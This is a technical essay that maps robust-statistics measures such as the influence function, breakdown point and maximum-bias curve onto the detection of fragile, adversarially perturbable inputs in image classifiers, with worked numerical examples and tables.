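# Influence Functions, Breakdown Points and the Label-Free Detection of Fragile Classifier Inputs

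## Fragile inputs and what can be known about them without labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. An input is fragile if a very small change to it, often one that no person would notice, makes the classifier assign a different class. People who use classifiers to read medical scans or steer cars want to identify fragile inputs, and they need to do so when the input arrives, before anyone has supplied the correct class.

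Two measures of stability from robust statistics, the study of estimates computed from partly bad data, can be adapted to classifiers. The influence function gives the effect of a very small contamination of the data, and the breakdown point gives the amount of contamination that ruins an estimate. Similarly, one can measure how fast a classifier's output changes at a given input and how far that input must move before the predicted class changes, both without knowing the correct class.

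### From pixels to a predicted class

A digital image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes (airplanes, cats, trucks and so on). Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so it amounts to 3,072 numbers. A neural network turns this list, x, into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

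p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Engineers read these numbers as probabilities, though a high one does not guarantee a correct prediction.

The gradient with respect to the input gives, for each number in the image, the rate at which a chosen output, such as a logit, changes when that number alone changes. Training uses a different gradient, taken with respect to the network's weights. One backward pass through the network computes all 3,072 rates, so the input gradient takes little compute.

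Calling a change small requires a measure of its size. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, its l2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its l-infinity norm is the largest single change, so an l-infinity limit allows every value in the image to change by up to that amount. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that images often store 8 bits per value, so the smallest step is 1/255 of the range. The usual l-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is eight such steps, 8/255, or about 3% of the range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and it is still one of the standard settings that Bunzel (2026) compared across 186 models in *VanillaBench*. The others are 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs,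 and an l2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to change a classifier's prediction, and the altered image is an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the closest image that a network would put in a chosen wrong class, and for every sample on every network they studied, they found one that was hard to tell from the original. Their results suggest that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 left no image correctly classified, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left 51% correctly classified even though it made the digits hardly readable.

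Harmful directions are plentiful. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted class changes) was close. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. Fifty directions give an adversary many options, but they are a small share of the 3,072 input dimensions, so random noise will mostly miss them.

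### Logit margin, input margin and fragility

Two quantities describe how near a prediction is to changing. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, and a single run of the classifier gives it. The input margin is the length of the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class:

d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the class of x + δ differs from the class of x

An input x is fragile at radius ε if its input margin d(x) is at most ε. This definition comes from *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024), which calls such inputs "non-robust" and studies when the logit margin can be used in place of the input margin.

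A made-up classifier shows how the two differ. Let it sort images of only two pixels into cats and dogs, with a cat logit of 4x₁ + x₂ and a dog logit of x₁ + 5x₂. For the image (0.60, 0.40) the logits are 2.8 and 2.6. The prediction is cat, the logit margin is 0.2 and the softmax probability is 55%. The gap between the logits is 3x₁ − 4x₂, with the gradient (3, −4) at every point. An adversary who lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε reduces the gap by 7ε, the most that an l-infinity limit of ε allows. The gap closes at ε = 0.2/7, about 0.029, and that is the input margin. Since 8/255 is about 0.031, the image is fragile at 8/255. (In the l2 norm one divides by the gradient's length, 5, and gets an input margin of 0.04.)

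Multiplying every weight by ten raises the logit margin to 2 and the softmax probability to 88%, but the boundary does not move and the input margin is still 0.029. Confidence therefore determines the distance to the boundary only if the slope is also known.

Real images have thousands of values, and small shifts to them add up. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out that shifting each of n inputs by ε can move a linear score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. In their test on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, shifts with ε at 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

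Fragility depends on the classifier and the radius, and a badly chosen pair makes the idea useless. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary network that classified 94.38% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0% under attack at a radius of 8/255. When every input is fragile, a fragility warning cannot help tell them apart. The idea becomes useful after adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, because only some inputs then remain fragile. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies input margins to microscope slides of lung cancer, sets the same condition for using them. For an ordinary network, one can also choose a much smaller radius.

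### Fragile, wrong, unfamiliar and tampered inputs

Research on unreliable predictions includes misclassification detection, out-of-distribution detection and selective classification, in which the classifier may decline to answer. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that these branches share the aim of filtering out erroneous predictions. Detecting fragile predictions does not fit this aim neatly, because a fragile prediction may be correct.

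Whether an input is misclassified depends on its true label, while its fragility depends only on the classifier and the input. Still, misclassified inputs tend to be more fragile. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) estimated input margins in the l-infinity norm for an ordinary image network and found a median of 0.00089 for correct predictions and 0.00017 for wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct prediction has a larger estimated margin than a randomly chosen wrong one about 83% of the time. The margin is therefore a useful hint about whether a prediction is correct, but the margins of correct and wrong predictions overlap a great deal. Adversarial training increased both medians but left the overlap unchanged.

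An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input is unlike the training data. Ngnawé and colleagues give the example of photographs of house numbers fed to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no class for them. Such an image can lie far from every boundary and so be quite stable. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks (2016) found that the top softmax probability tends to be lower for both misclassified and unfamiliar inputs, which may be one reason people conflate the two. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats detecting misclassified inputs and detecting unfamiliar ones as complementary tasks.

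A tampered input is already an adversarial example, while a fragile input is usually an untampered one that happens to have an adversarial example nearby. The two can overlap, because an attack that stops as soon as the class changes leaves the altered input just across the decision boundary, where another small change can reverse the effect. *NCCR* (2025) uses this to detect attacks by flagging inputs that are much less stable than clean images usually are. But an adversary can continue past the boundary. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a digit classifier in one large step, it misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

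### What a missing label hides

Tao and colleagues' experiments let us calculate what share of inputs are fragile, misclassified, both or neither. They trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 84.08% on untouched images, 51.98% when perturbations of up to 8/255 were chosen to make its predictions wrong, and 96.92% when perturbations of the same size were chosen to make them right. Subtracting these accuracies gives the figures in the table, where "stable" means not fragile at 8/255.

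| | Stable | Fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | about 52% | about 32% |
| Prediction wrong | at most 3% | at least 13% |

The lower row gives only bounds because some wrong predictions may change into other wrong ones, and the count of helpful perturbations leaves out these changes. The upper row could also shift a little, since a stronger attack might find more fragile images.

About 70% of the fragile predictions here were correct. At least 80% of the wrong predictions were fragile, compared with fewer than 40% of the correct ones. Even a perfect detector of fragile inputs would therefore be a mediocre detector of errors, though someone who trusted only the stable predictions would see few mistakes. Newer models have fewer fragile inputs, but still a good many. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of images correctly without an attack and 75.28%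 under attack, so about 18% are correct but fragile. The average across 30 ImageNet models at 4/255 is about 26%.

A label-free score is computed from the model and the input alone, so it is available for every input as it arrives. Accuracy under attack describes a labelled test set as a whole and does not identify which future images are at risk. Tao and colleagues define "stability risk" as the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the radius can change the prediction, whatever the true class. They prove that it is the sum of the two fragile cells in the table. An operator without labels can therefore estimate the sum, here at least 45%, but cannot divide it between right and wrong predictions.

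So a changed prediction may be a correction, and such corrections are easy to produce. Helpful perturbations raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 94.38% to 100%. They also raised accuracy to 100% for a network trained on labels that were 90% noise, from 9.8% on clean images. Tao and colleagues worry that someone could use such perturbations to make a bad model pass inspection. A warning from a fragility score means that the decision could easily have gone the other way, but it doesn't show which decision was right.

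Warnings also have a drawback if the classifier withholds its answer after each one, because it may refuse to classify ordinary images. *Playing it Safe* (2019) counts every such refusal as an error, so a classifier that always abstains has 0% adversarial error and 100% natural error.

### Why not attack every input?

The direct way to find out whether an input is fragile is to attack it. This needs no label, since one can aim the attack away from the predicted class instead of the true one, as Yan and Weng do. But an attack takes much more computation than an ordinary prediction, which needs only one run through the network. The strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 took 20 steps, each requiring a run through the network and a backward pass for the gradient. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, combines four attacks. In an extreme case, *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space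 Classifiers* (2025) reports about 427 seconds per image for AutoAttack, on an unusual kind of classifier that solves an optimisation problem for every input.

An attack at a fixed radius shows only whether it found a change within that radius. A failed attack doesn't prove the input stable, because a better one might have succeeded. Measuring the input margin requires searching for the nearest point on the boundary. Some programs can prove an input stable, but according to Ngnawé and colleagues, the exact ones are practical only up to about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values inside a network). They conclude that attacking each input is too slow for real-time use.

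Some methods save computation by examining the classifier only very close to the input and inferring its behavior farther away. Yan and Weng estimated input margins 46.5 times faster than standard methods by extrapolating linearly from the image. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to infinitesimal changes in a medical image in different directions.

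Such a measurement would be enough for the two-pixel classifier, because its slope is the same everywhere and the gap divided by the slope is the exact distance. A neural network's slope changes from place to place, so a measurement at nearly zero distance may not predict a failure at a distance that an adversary chooses. Mądry and colleagues saw early signs of this problem. As the permitted radius grew, the perturbations that their attacks found agreed less and less with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed against it.

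## Hampel's influence function and the breakdown point

Statisticians faced the problem of inferring large effects from small ones decades before anyone attacked a neural network. They wanted to know how far bad data can pull an estimate. The effect of a very small amount is easy to calculate, but a larger amount may do disproportionately more damage. For simple estimates such as the mean and the median, we can calculate the effect of any amount, and so check how well the effect of a small amount predicts when the estimate will fail.

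The course slides *Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw, 2019) give the annual incomes of ten people on a logarithmic scale. Nine lie between 9.52 and 10.47, or roughly $14,000 to $35,000, and the tenth is 15.21, or about $4 million. Adding the tenth raises the mean from 9.97 to 10.49, which is higher than any of the other nine values, and the standard deviation from 0.27 to 1.68, but it raises the median only from 9.96 to 9.98.

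A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean as an outlier, but it misses the large income, which is only 2.8 away. In a sample of ten, no value can be more than 9/√10, or 2.85, standard deviations from the mean, because a distant outlier also inflates the standard deviation. The income's score is 31 if we instead measure its distance from the median and divide by a scale based on the middle half of the data. Hampel (2001), in *Robust statistics*, notes a similar weakness in the most common formal rule for rejecting outliers, which can barely detect one distant outlier among ten observations.

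Bad values are common enough for this to matter. In *Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1973) collected reports from several fields, including a spot check of a clinic's medical data that found 8–12% gross errors. He concluded that 5–10% of values are typically wrong.

### An estimator as a function of a distribution

An outlier's effect on an estimate depends on the other values in the sample. To get a general result, the statistician Frank Hampel treated an estimator as a function T that takes a probability distribution F and returns a number. For the mean, T(F) is the average of F. For the median, T(F) = F⁻¹(1/2), the point with half the probability below it. Ruiz-Gazen (2011) explains in *Robust Statistics* that a sample is a special case, a distribution that gives each of n observations probability 1/n, and that applying T to it gives the sample mean or median.

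Once T accepts any distribution, one can apply it to one that is slightly wrong. In 1964 Peter Huber proposed a simple model of this:

F_ε = (1 − ε)F + εH

An observation comes from the intended distribution F with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution H with probability ε. Here ε is the share of the data that comes from H, not a distance in pixel values.

Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, uses this model to show why the mean is not robust. The cumulative probabilities of F_ε differ from those of F by at most ε, so the two distributions are hard to tell apart when ε is small. But if F has mean zero, the mean of F_ε is ε times the mean of H, which can be arbitrarily large, so the means of F and F_ε can be arbitrarily far apart even when ε is small.

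Even contamination that isn't extreme can do harm. For purely normal data, the standard deviation is a more precise measure of spread than the mean deviation, which is the average distance from the mean. In 1960 John Tukey mixed normal data with a small share of values from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation. According to Hampel's 1973 survey, a share of 0.18% is enough to make the mean deviation more precise.

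### The influence function of the mean and the median

The influence function gives the effect of a tiny amount of contamination at a single point x. Write Δ_x for the distribution that puts all its probability at x. Then

IF(x) = lim (ε → 0) of [T((1 − ε)F + εΔ_x) − T(F)] / ε

*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) describes the influence function as essentially the first derivative of the estimator. Dividing the change in the estimate by ε, the fraction of contamination, gives the change per unit of contamination. When IF(x) is 3, replacing 1% of the probability with a point mass at x moves the estimate by about 0.03.

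The mean takes one line. If F has mean μ, the contaminated mean is (1 − ε)μ + εx. Subtracting μ leaves ε(x − μ), and dividing by ε gives

IF(x) = x − μ

The influence grows without limit as x moves away from the mean. The income data are a small example of this. Multiplying the change in the mean by the sample size of ten gives 5.24, the distance from the tenth value to the mean of the other nine.

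For the median, let F have median m and density f, and put the contamination at some x above m. The new median t lies a little above m. If ε is small enough, t is still below x, so only clean data lie below it, and they must make up half of the total:

(1 − ε)F(t) = 1/2, so F(t) = 1/(2(1 − ε)), which is about 1/2 + ε/2

The median has to move far enough to pass an extra ε/2 of the clean probability. Near m the density is f(m), so the distance is about ε/(2f(m)). Contamination below m has the opposite effect, and the result is

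IF(x) = 1/(2f(m)) for x above m, and −1/(2f(m)) for x below m

The influence of x on the median depends only on which side of the median x is on. An income of $4 million affects the median as much as one of $40,000, if both are above it. For a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density at the centre is 0.399 and the influence is ±1.253.

The influence function also gives an estimator's precision on clean data. In large samples, the variance of the estimate is the average of IF(x)² over F, divided by the sample size. For standard normal data, that average is 1 for the mean and 1.253², or 1.57, for the median. The median protects against outliers but is less precise than the mean on these data. Its efficiency is the ratio of the two averages, 64%, which means the mean needs only 64 observations to be as precise as the median is with 100.

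### Gross errors and small shifts

Hampel summarized the influence function with several numbers. One is the gross-error sensitivity, the function's largest absolute value over all x. It measures the most that a small amount of contamination can shift the estimate, per unit of contamination. At the standard normal distribution, it is infinite for the mean and 1.253 for the median.

We have to take the largest value of the influence function because influence can be zero in some places and large in others. Tukey's bisquare estimator gradually reduces the weight of distant observations and ignores those beyond a cut-off. On the income data, Rousseeuw gets an estimate of 9.96 with or without the tenth person. An observation at 15.21 has no influence on this estimate, but one at 11 might.

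The local-shift sensitivity concerns the effect of moving an observation slightly instead of adding a wild one. It is the largest value of

|IF(y) − IF(x)| / |y − x|

over all pairs of points x and y, which amounts to the steepest slope of the influence function. Here the mean does better than the median. Its influence function has slope 1 everywhere, so if one of n observations moves by 0.01, the mean moves by 0.01/n. The median's influence function jumps from −1.253 to 1.253 at the centre, so its local-shift sensitivity is infinite. In practice this means that rounding the data can disturb the median a little more than its bounded influence suggests. Hampel ranked such local inaccuracies as usually the least harmful kind, and among the possible repairs to an estimator he put a limit on gross-error sensitivity first and a limit on local-shift sensitivity second.

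### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of arbitrary data that can make an estimate useless. Hampel introduced it in his 1968 doctoral thesis and published the definition in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971). That version uses the Prokhorov distance between distributions, which allows for both a small share of wild values and slight rounding of all the others. Hampel (2005) says he was inspired by a 1967 paper in which Joseph Hodges defined a more limited idea, an estimator's "tolerance of extreme values".

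The most common version of the breakdown point today, which David Donoho and Peter Huber proposed in 1983, needs no probability theory. For a sample of n observations, it is m/n, where m is the smallest number of observations that, when replaced with arbitrary values, can move the estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing one observation is enough for the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which goes to zero as the sample grows. Moving the median of nine incomes arbitrarily far takes five replacements, because with four the median still lies between the smallest and largest of the original values.

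If an estimator of a central value shifts with the data, so that adding 5 to every observation adds 5 to the estimate, its breakdown point can be at most about 50%. When more than half of the data are bad, the sample doesn't show which part is real. Without the shift condition, the breakdown point is meaningless, because a rule that always returns 7 never breaks down. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, judge that the concept has been most successful for estimates of location, scale and regression, where conditions of this kind are natural.

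A measure of spread can fail by going to infinity or by collapsing to zero, which is a problem because formulas such as the outlier score above divide by it. Each failure requires corrupting some fraction of the data, and Rousseeuw takes the smaller of the two fractions as the breakdown point. The interquartile range is the distance between the points that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data, so moving a quarter of the observations far enough to one side can make it arbitrarily large. The median absolute deviation is the median of the observations' distances from their own median, and it breaks down only when half of the data are corrupted.

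| Estimator | Gross-error sensitivity | Local-shift sensitivity | Breakdown point | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | infinite | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Median | 1.253 | infinite | 50% | 64% |
| Standard deviation | infinite | infinite | 0% | 100% |
| Interquartile range | 1.167 | infinite | 25% | 37% |
| Median absolute deviation | 1.167 | infinite | 50% | 37% |

The sensitivities and efficiencies are for a standard normal distribution, and the breakdown points are for large samples. The last two estimators are scaled by a constant to equal the standard deviation on normal data.

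In 2001 Hampel called the breakdown point often the first and most important number to look at, before any details of local robustness. He put gross errors at 1–10% of routine scientific data and noted that in medicine they can easily exceed 20%. An estimator that breaks down at 10% is unsafe for such data, even if a tiny contamination barely affects it. But in 1973 he had called the breakdown point a weak and simple measure, though an important one, and said that the richest information comes from infinitesimal changes. The influence function describes the effect of these changes with a curve rather than a single number. It shows where a bad observation does the most harm, which lets a statistician design an estimator to limit that harm.

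A high breakdown point is harder to get when there are many parameters to estimate. Hampel cites a result by Ricardo Maronna and others that in regression with p parameters, every "nice" procedure has a breakdown point of at most 1/p, which is 5% for 20 parameters. Other procedures reach 50% in principle, but they need so much computation that one can usually only approximate them.

### The tangent and the nearest singularity

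Hampel, Ronchetti and colleagues (2005), in *Robust Statistics*, a textbook first published in 1986, compare the two measures to properties of an ordinary function. The influence function corresponds to the derivative, which is the slope of the tangent at a point. The breakdown point corresponds to the distance from that point to the nearest singularity, where the function goes to infinity. They also use a bridge analogy, which they credit to Huber (1972), in *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics*. An engineer wants to know how much the bridge bends under a very light load and how heavy a load will make it collapse. Rousseeuw traces the mechanical version to Galileo. A beam bends in proportion to a small weight, but the bending stops being proportional as the weight grows, and at some weight the beam snaps.

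What lies between the tangent and the singularity is the maximum-bias curve. For each fraction ε it gives the worst error that any contamination of that size can cause:

B(ε) = the largest |T((1 − ε)F + εH) − T(F)| over all distributions H

In his 2005 comment, Hampel describes this function as a bridge between the model and the pole, or singularity. The slope of the curve near zero is the gross-error sensitivity, and the fraction at which the curve becomes infinite is the breakdown point. For the mean, B(ε) is infinite for every ε above zero, so there is no curve to draw.

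For the median one can write the curve down exactly. The contamination pushes the median furthest to the right if all of it lies to the right of where the median ends up. Only clean data then lie below the new median t, which is the situation in the derivation above, except that ε no longer has to be tiny. With Φ for the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, (1 − ε)Φ(t) = 1/2, and so

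B(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

The slope of this curve at zero is the gross-error sensitivity, 1.253. The influence function alone therefore gives a predicted worst bias of 1.253ε. The table compares this prediction with the true curve, in standard deviations of the clean data.

| Contaminated fraction ε | Worst bias of the median | Straight-line prediction | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.066 | 0.063 | 5% |
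| 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.157 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 0.431 | 0.313 | 27% |
| 0.40 | 0.967 | 0.501 | 48% |
| 0.49 | 2.06 | 0.614 | 70% |
| 0.50 | infinite | 0.627 | – |

The prediction is always too low because the true bias curve bends upwards. At 5% contamination it is still good enough for most purposes, but at 25%, halfway to breakdown, it misses more than a quarter of the bias. At 50% it gives 0.627, although the true bias is unbounded.

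Courses in robust statistics teach that the straight line is likely to be useful up to the breakdown point. The table shows that this rule is only rough. For the median, the line is accurate for about the first quarter of the distance to the breakdown point and then gets steadily worse, so the breakdown point is better treated as the outer limit of the line's usefulness than as the end of the range where it is accurate. Applying the rule also requires knowing the breakdown point, which the influence function does not provide.

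The median is also a favourable case. Rousseeuw notes that, for every ε, the median has the smallest maximum bias of any location estimator that shifts by the same amount as the data.

### Same slope, different breakdown points

A steep slope does not always go with an early breakdown, so the slope is not a reliable warning without an accurate curve. Two well-known estimators show this.

The 10% trimmed mean discards the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of the data and averages the rest. Huber's estimator keeps all the observations but limits the pull of each one. It is the value t for which the pulls add up to zero, where an observation x pulls with strength x − t, up to a cut-off of b in either direction. Suppose that the standard deviation of the clean data is known to be 1 and that b is 1.28, the point that a standard normal variable exceeds 10% of the time. Both estimators then have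 the same influence function:

IF(x) = x/0.8 for x between −1.28 and 1.28, and ±1.28/0.8 = ±1.60 beyond

The 0.8 is the share of clean data between the two cut-offs. An outlier influences the trimmed mean even when it is trimmed, because the trimming removes a fixed number of observations. Each outlier removed from the top leaves in a large but genuine value that would otherwise have been removed, and this raises the average.

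All the local measures therefore agree. Both estimators have a gross-error sensitivity of 1.60, a local-shift sensitivity of 1.25 and an efficiency of about 94%. Their breakdown points are 10% and 50%. If slightly more than a tenth of the data are bad and all lie on one side, the trimming can't remove them all, and a single one left in the average can carry it anywhere. In Huber's estimator, no bad observation can pull harder than 1.28 and every good observation can pull back just as hard, so the good ones win as long as they are the majority. (Rousseeuw compares the same two estimators at 25% trimming, where the breakdown points are 25% and 50%. His slides give the matching cut-off as 1.35, but the correct value is 0.67.)

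One can calculate both maximum-bias curves by placing all the contamination far out on one side.

| Contaminated fraction ε | Straight-line prediction for both | 10% trimmed mean | Huber's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| 0.09 | 0.144 | 0.181 | 0.159 |
| 0.11 | 0.176 | infinite | 0.199 |
| 0.25 | 0.401 | infinite | 0.549 |
| 0.40 | 0.641 | infinite | 1.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.801 | infinite | infinite |

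The trimmed mean breaks down more abruptly than the median. The median's worst bias rises more and more steeply as contamination approaches 50%, so measurements at 30% and 40% would give some warning. The trimmed mean's worst bias is only 0.21 just below 10% contamination and infinite just above it. Nine tenths of the way to breakdown, the tangent is off by only a fifth. A good fit between the tangent and the curve is therefore no evidence that the breakdown point is far away.

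A small real data set shows the same jump. In 1908 the statistician who wrote as Student illustrated his t-test with measurements of how much longer ten patients slept with one drug than with another, and many textbooks copied them as an example of normally distributed data. Hampel's 1973 survey lists the differences, in hours, as 0.0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 (for two patients), 1.4, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.6. Suppose a typist leaves out the decimal point in the largest value, so that 4.6 becomes 46, and then in the second largest, so that 2.4 becomes 24.

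| Estimate (hours) | As recorded | One point missing | Two points missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.58 | 5.72 | 7.88 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.40 | 1.40 | 4.10 |
| Huber's estimator | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Median | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

After the first mistake the trimmed mean looks as safe as the median. The second mistake nearly triples it.

Huber's estimator needs a measure of spread here because its cut-off of 1.28 is in standard deviations and the true standard deviation is unknown. The table uses the median absolute deviation, which has the same value in all three columns. The ordinary standard deviation would have grown with each mistake and let the wrong values shift the estimate further. Rousseeuw points out that such an estimator is only as robust as the scale estimate inside it. The same problem arises in choosing the scale estimate, because the interquartile range and the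 median absolute deviation have identical influence functions on normal data but break down at 25% and 50% respectively.

The breakdown point doesn't determine the slope either. Huber's estimator with a known scale has a breakdown point of 50% whatever the cut-off, but its maximum bias grows with the cut-off. With a cut-off of 10 standard deviations, its gross-error sensitivity is about 10, and 5% contamination can move it by 0.53. The median has the same breakdown point, but the same contamination moves it by at most 0.066, an eighth as much.

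## From a sample of data to a single input

Two estimators can react identically to a small amount of bad data, even if one breaks down when 10% of the data is bad and the other at 50%. We need to define what corresponds to bad data and to breakdown for a trained network and a single image before we can ask whether something similar happens with classifiers. The table proposes a counterpart for each of the main quantities. The logit gap is the logit of the predicted class minus that of the runner-up.

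| Estimator and its data | Classifier and one input |
|---|---|
| Contaminated fraction ε | Perturbation radius r |
| Influence function | Gradient of the logit gap with respect to the input |
| Gross-error sensitivity | Dual norm of that gradient |
| Breakdown point | Input margin |
| Maximum-bias curve | Worst loss of logit margin within radius r |

### Why the rows match

The fraction and the radius both limit the size of a corruption but not its form. In Huber's model, the contamination may follow any distribution, provided it makes up at most a fraction ε of the data. An adversary may likewise make any change to the image whose norm is at most r. Statisticians still set the limit this way. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) compares adversaries of different strength, from one that only redraws some points from the clean distribution to one that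 adapts to the data, and allows each the same fraction of points.

The influence function and the gradient are both derivatives at the unperturbed starting point. *Visually Communicating and Teaching Intuition for Influence Functions* (Fisher and Kennedy, 2019) draws the influence function as the slope of a curve. When a distribution is mixed with a small share of another, the estimate initially changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all points, of the influence times the change in probability. For a classifier, the corresponding sum multiplies each entry of the gradient by the change in that pixel value. Each point where a bad observation could land thus corresponds to a number in the image. The match is slightly loose because probabilities must add up to one, so extra probability at one point has to come from somewhere else, whereas a pixel can change alone.

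The dual norm of a gradient is the largest rate of change that any direction of norm 1 can produce. Under an l2 limit it is the gradient's ordinary length. Under an l-infinity limit it is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, because the adversary can shift every pixel at once. Gross-error sensitivity is also a dual norm. An adversary with a fixed amount of probability to place does best by putting all of it at the most sensitive point, so the gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function. The closest equivalent for images is a limit on the sum of the absolute pixel changes, for which the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of the gradient.

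The breakdown point and the input margin are each the smallest budget an adversary needs to cause a failure. The last row of the table connects them to the slopes.

### The margin-loss curve

Let i be the predicted class of an image x, and let the lead of class i be its logit minus the highest of the other logits. At x itself the lead is the logit margin, m. Define

L(r) = m − (the smallest lead of class i at x + δ, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r)

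L(r) is the most by which an adversary with radius r can reduce the lead, m. It starts at zero and never decreases as r grows, since a larger radius allows every change that a smaller one does. The class changes when the lead falls to zero, so the input margin is the radius at which L(r) reaches m.

The slope at the start follows from the gradient. Let v be the gradient of the logit gap at x. A small change δ alters the gap by about v·δ, the sum of the products of their entries, and the worst δ of norm r lowers it by r times the dual norm of v. Hence

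L(r) ≈ r‖v‖\* for small r,

where ‖v‖\* is the dual norm. The network must have a gradient at x, and no third class may tie with the runner-up.

In the two-pixel classifier of cats and dogs, v is (3, −4) and its dual norm under an l-infinity limit is 7. The curve is the straight line 7r, which reaches the logit margin of 0.2 at a radius of 0.029. Adding the term 100(x₂ − 0.40)² to the dog logit changes the curve to 7r + 100r², which reaches 0.2 at a smaller radius. The logits, softmax probabilities and gradient at the image (0.60, 0.40) do not change, because the term and its gradient are both zero there. Subtracting the term instead bends the curve downward.

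| Radius r | L(r), original classifier | L(r), term added | L(r), term subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Input margin | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.053 |

At 8/255, or 0.031, the image is fragile for two of these classifiers and stable for the third, although all three have the same logits and gradient at that image. The median's maximum-bias curve always lies above its tangent, so the tangent underestimates the bias, but a margin-loss curve can lie above or below its tangent.

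### Where the correspondence fails

Hampel's contamination changes the data behind an estimate. An adversary who attacks a classifier in use leaves the training data and weights alone and changes the input, usually by shifting very many pixels slightly. If we treat the pixel values as the observations and the logit gap as the estimate, local-shift sensitivity describes this attack better than gross-error sensitivity does. A gross error would be more like a speck of dirt on the lens, which replaces a few pixel values with arbitrary ones. The median has a small gross-error sensitivity but an infinite local-shift sensitivity, so protection against one kind of change is no evidence of protection against the other.

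An estimator breaks down when its error can grow without limit, whereas a classifier fails when the lead of the predicted class reaches zero, and the logits may behave normally there. At a breakdown point, the worst bias is infinite while the tangent stays finite, so the tangent must become inaccurate before that point. The input margin sets no such limit, because the margin-loss curve has no singularity where the class changes. The two-pixel classifier's tangent, for example, is exact at the boundary and beyond it. The median's breakdown point is also about 50% for any sample, while a classifier's input margin is different for every image.

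Finally, a breakdown point is a fraction with no units, but an input margin is a radius whose size depends on the norm, which is why the two-pixel image has two different input margins. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an l2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 limit of 0.5.

### An adversary who moves every observation

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators* (Lai and Bayraktar, 2018) falls between the two columns of the table. It keeps the estimator and its data set but lets the adversary see all N observations and change every one of them, provided the average of |Δxₙ|^p is at most η^p. With p = 1 this limits the average size of the changes, with p = 2 their root mean square, and as p goes to infinity the largest single change. The adversarial influence function is the limit, as η goes to zero, of the largest possible change in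 the estimate divided by η. Apart from a factor that comes from averaging, it is the dual norm of the estimate's gradient with respect to the observations, which take the place of pixels.

Lai and Bayraktar prove that no estimator in the large class they study does better against this adversary than the mean, which has a value of 1 for every p. Huber's estimator has the value β^(−1/p), where β is the share of observations inside the cut-off. They print √(1/β), which is the case p = 2. The table shows the values their formulas give for the estimators from the previous section, with β = 0.8 and, for the median, 101 observations.

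| Estimator | p = 1 | p = 2 | p → ∞ | Gross-error sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Huber's estimator | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1 | 1.60 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1 | 1.60 |
| Median | 101 | 10 | 1 | 1.253 |

For Huber's estimator, the value at p = 1 is the local-shift sensitivity of 1.25 from the previous section. The adversary uses its entire budget on an observation where the influence function is steepest.

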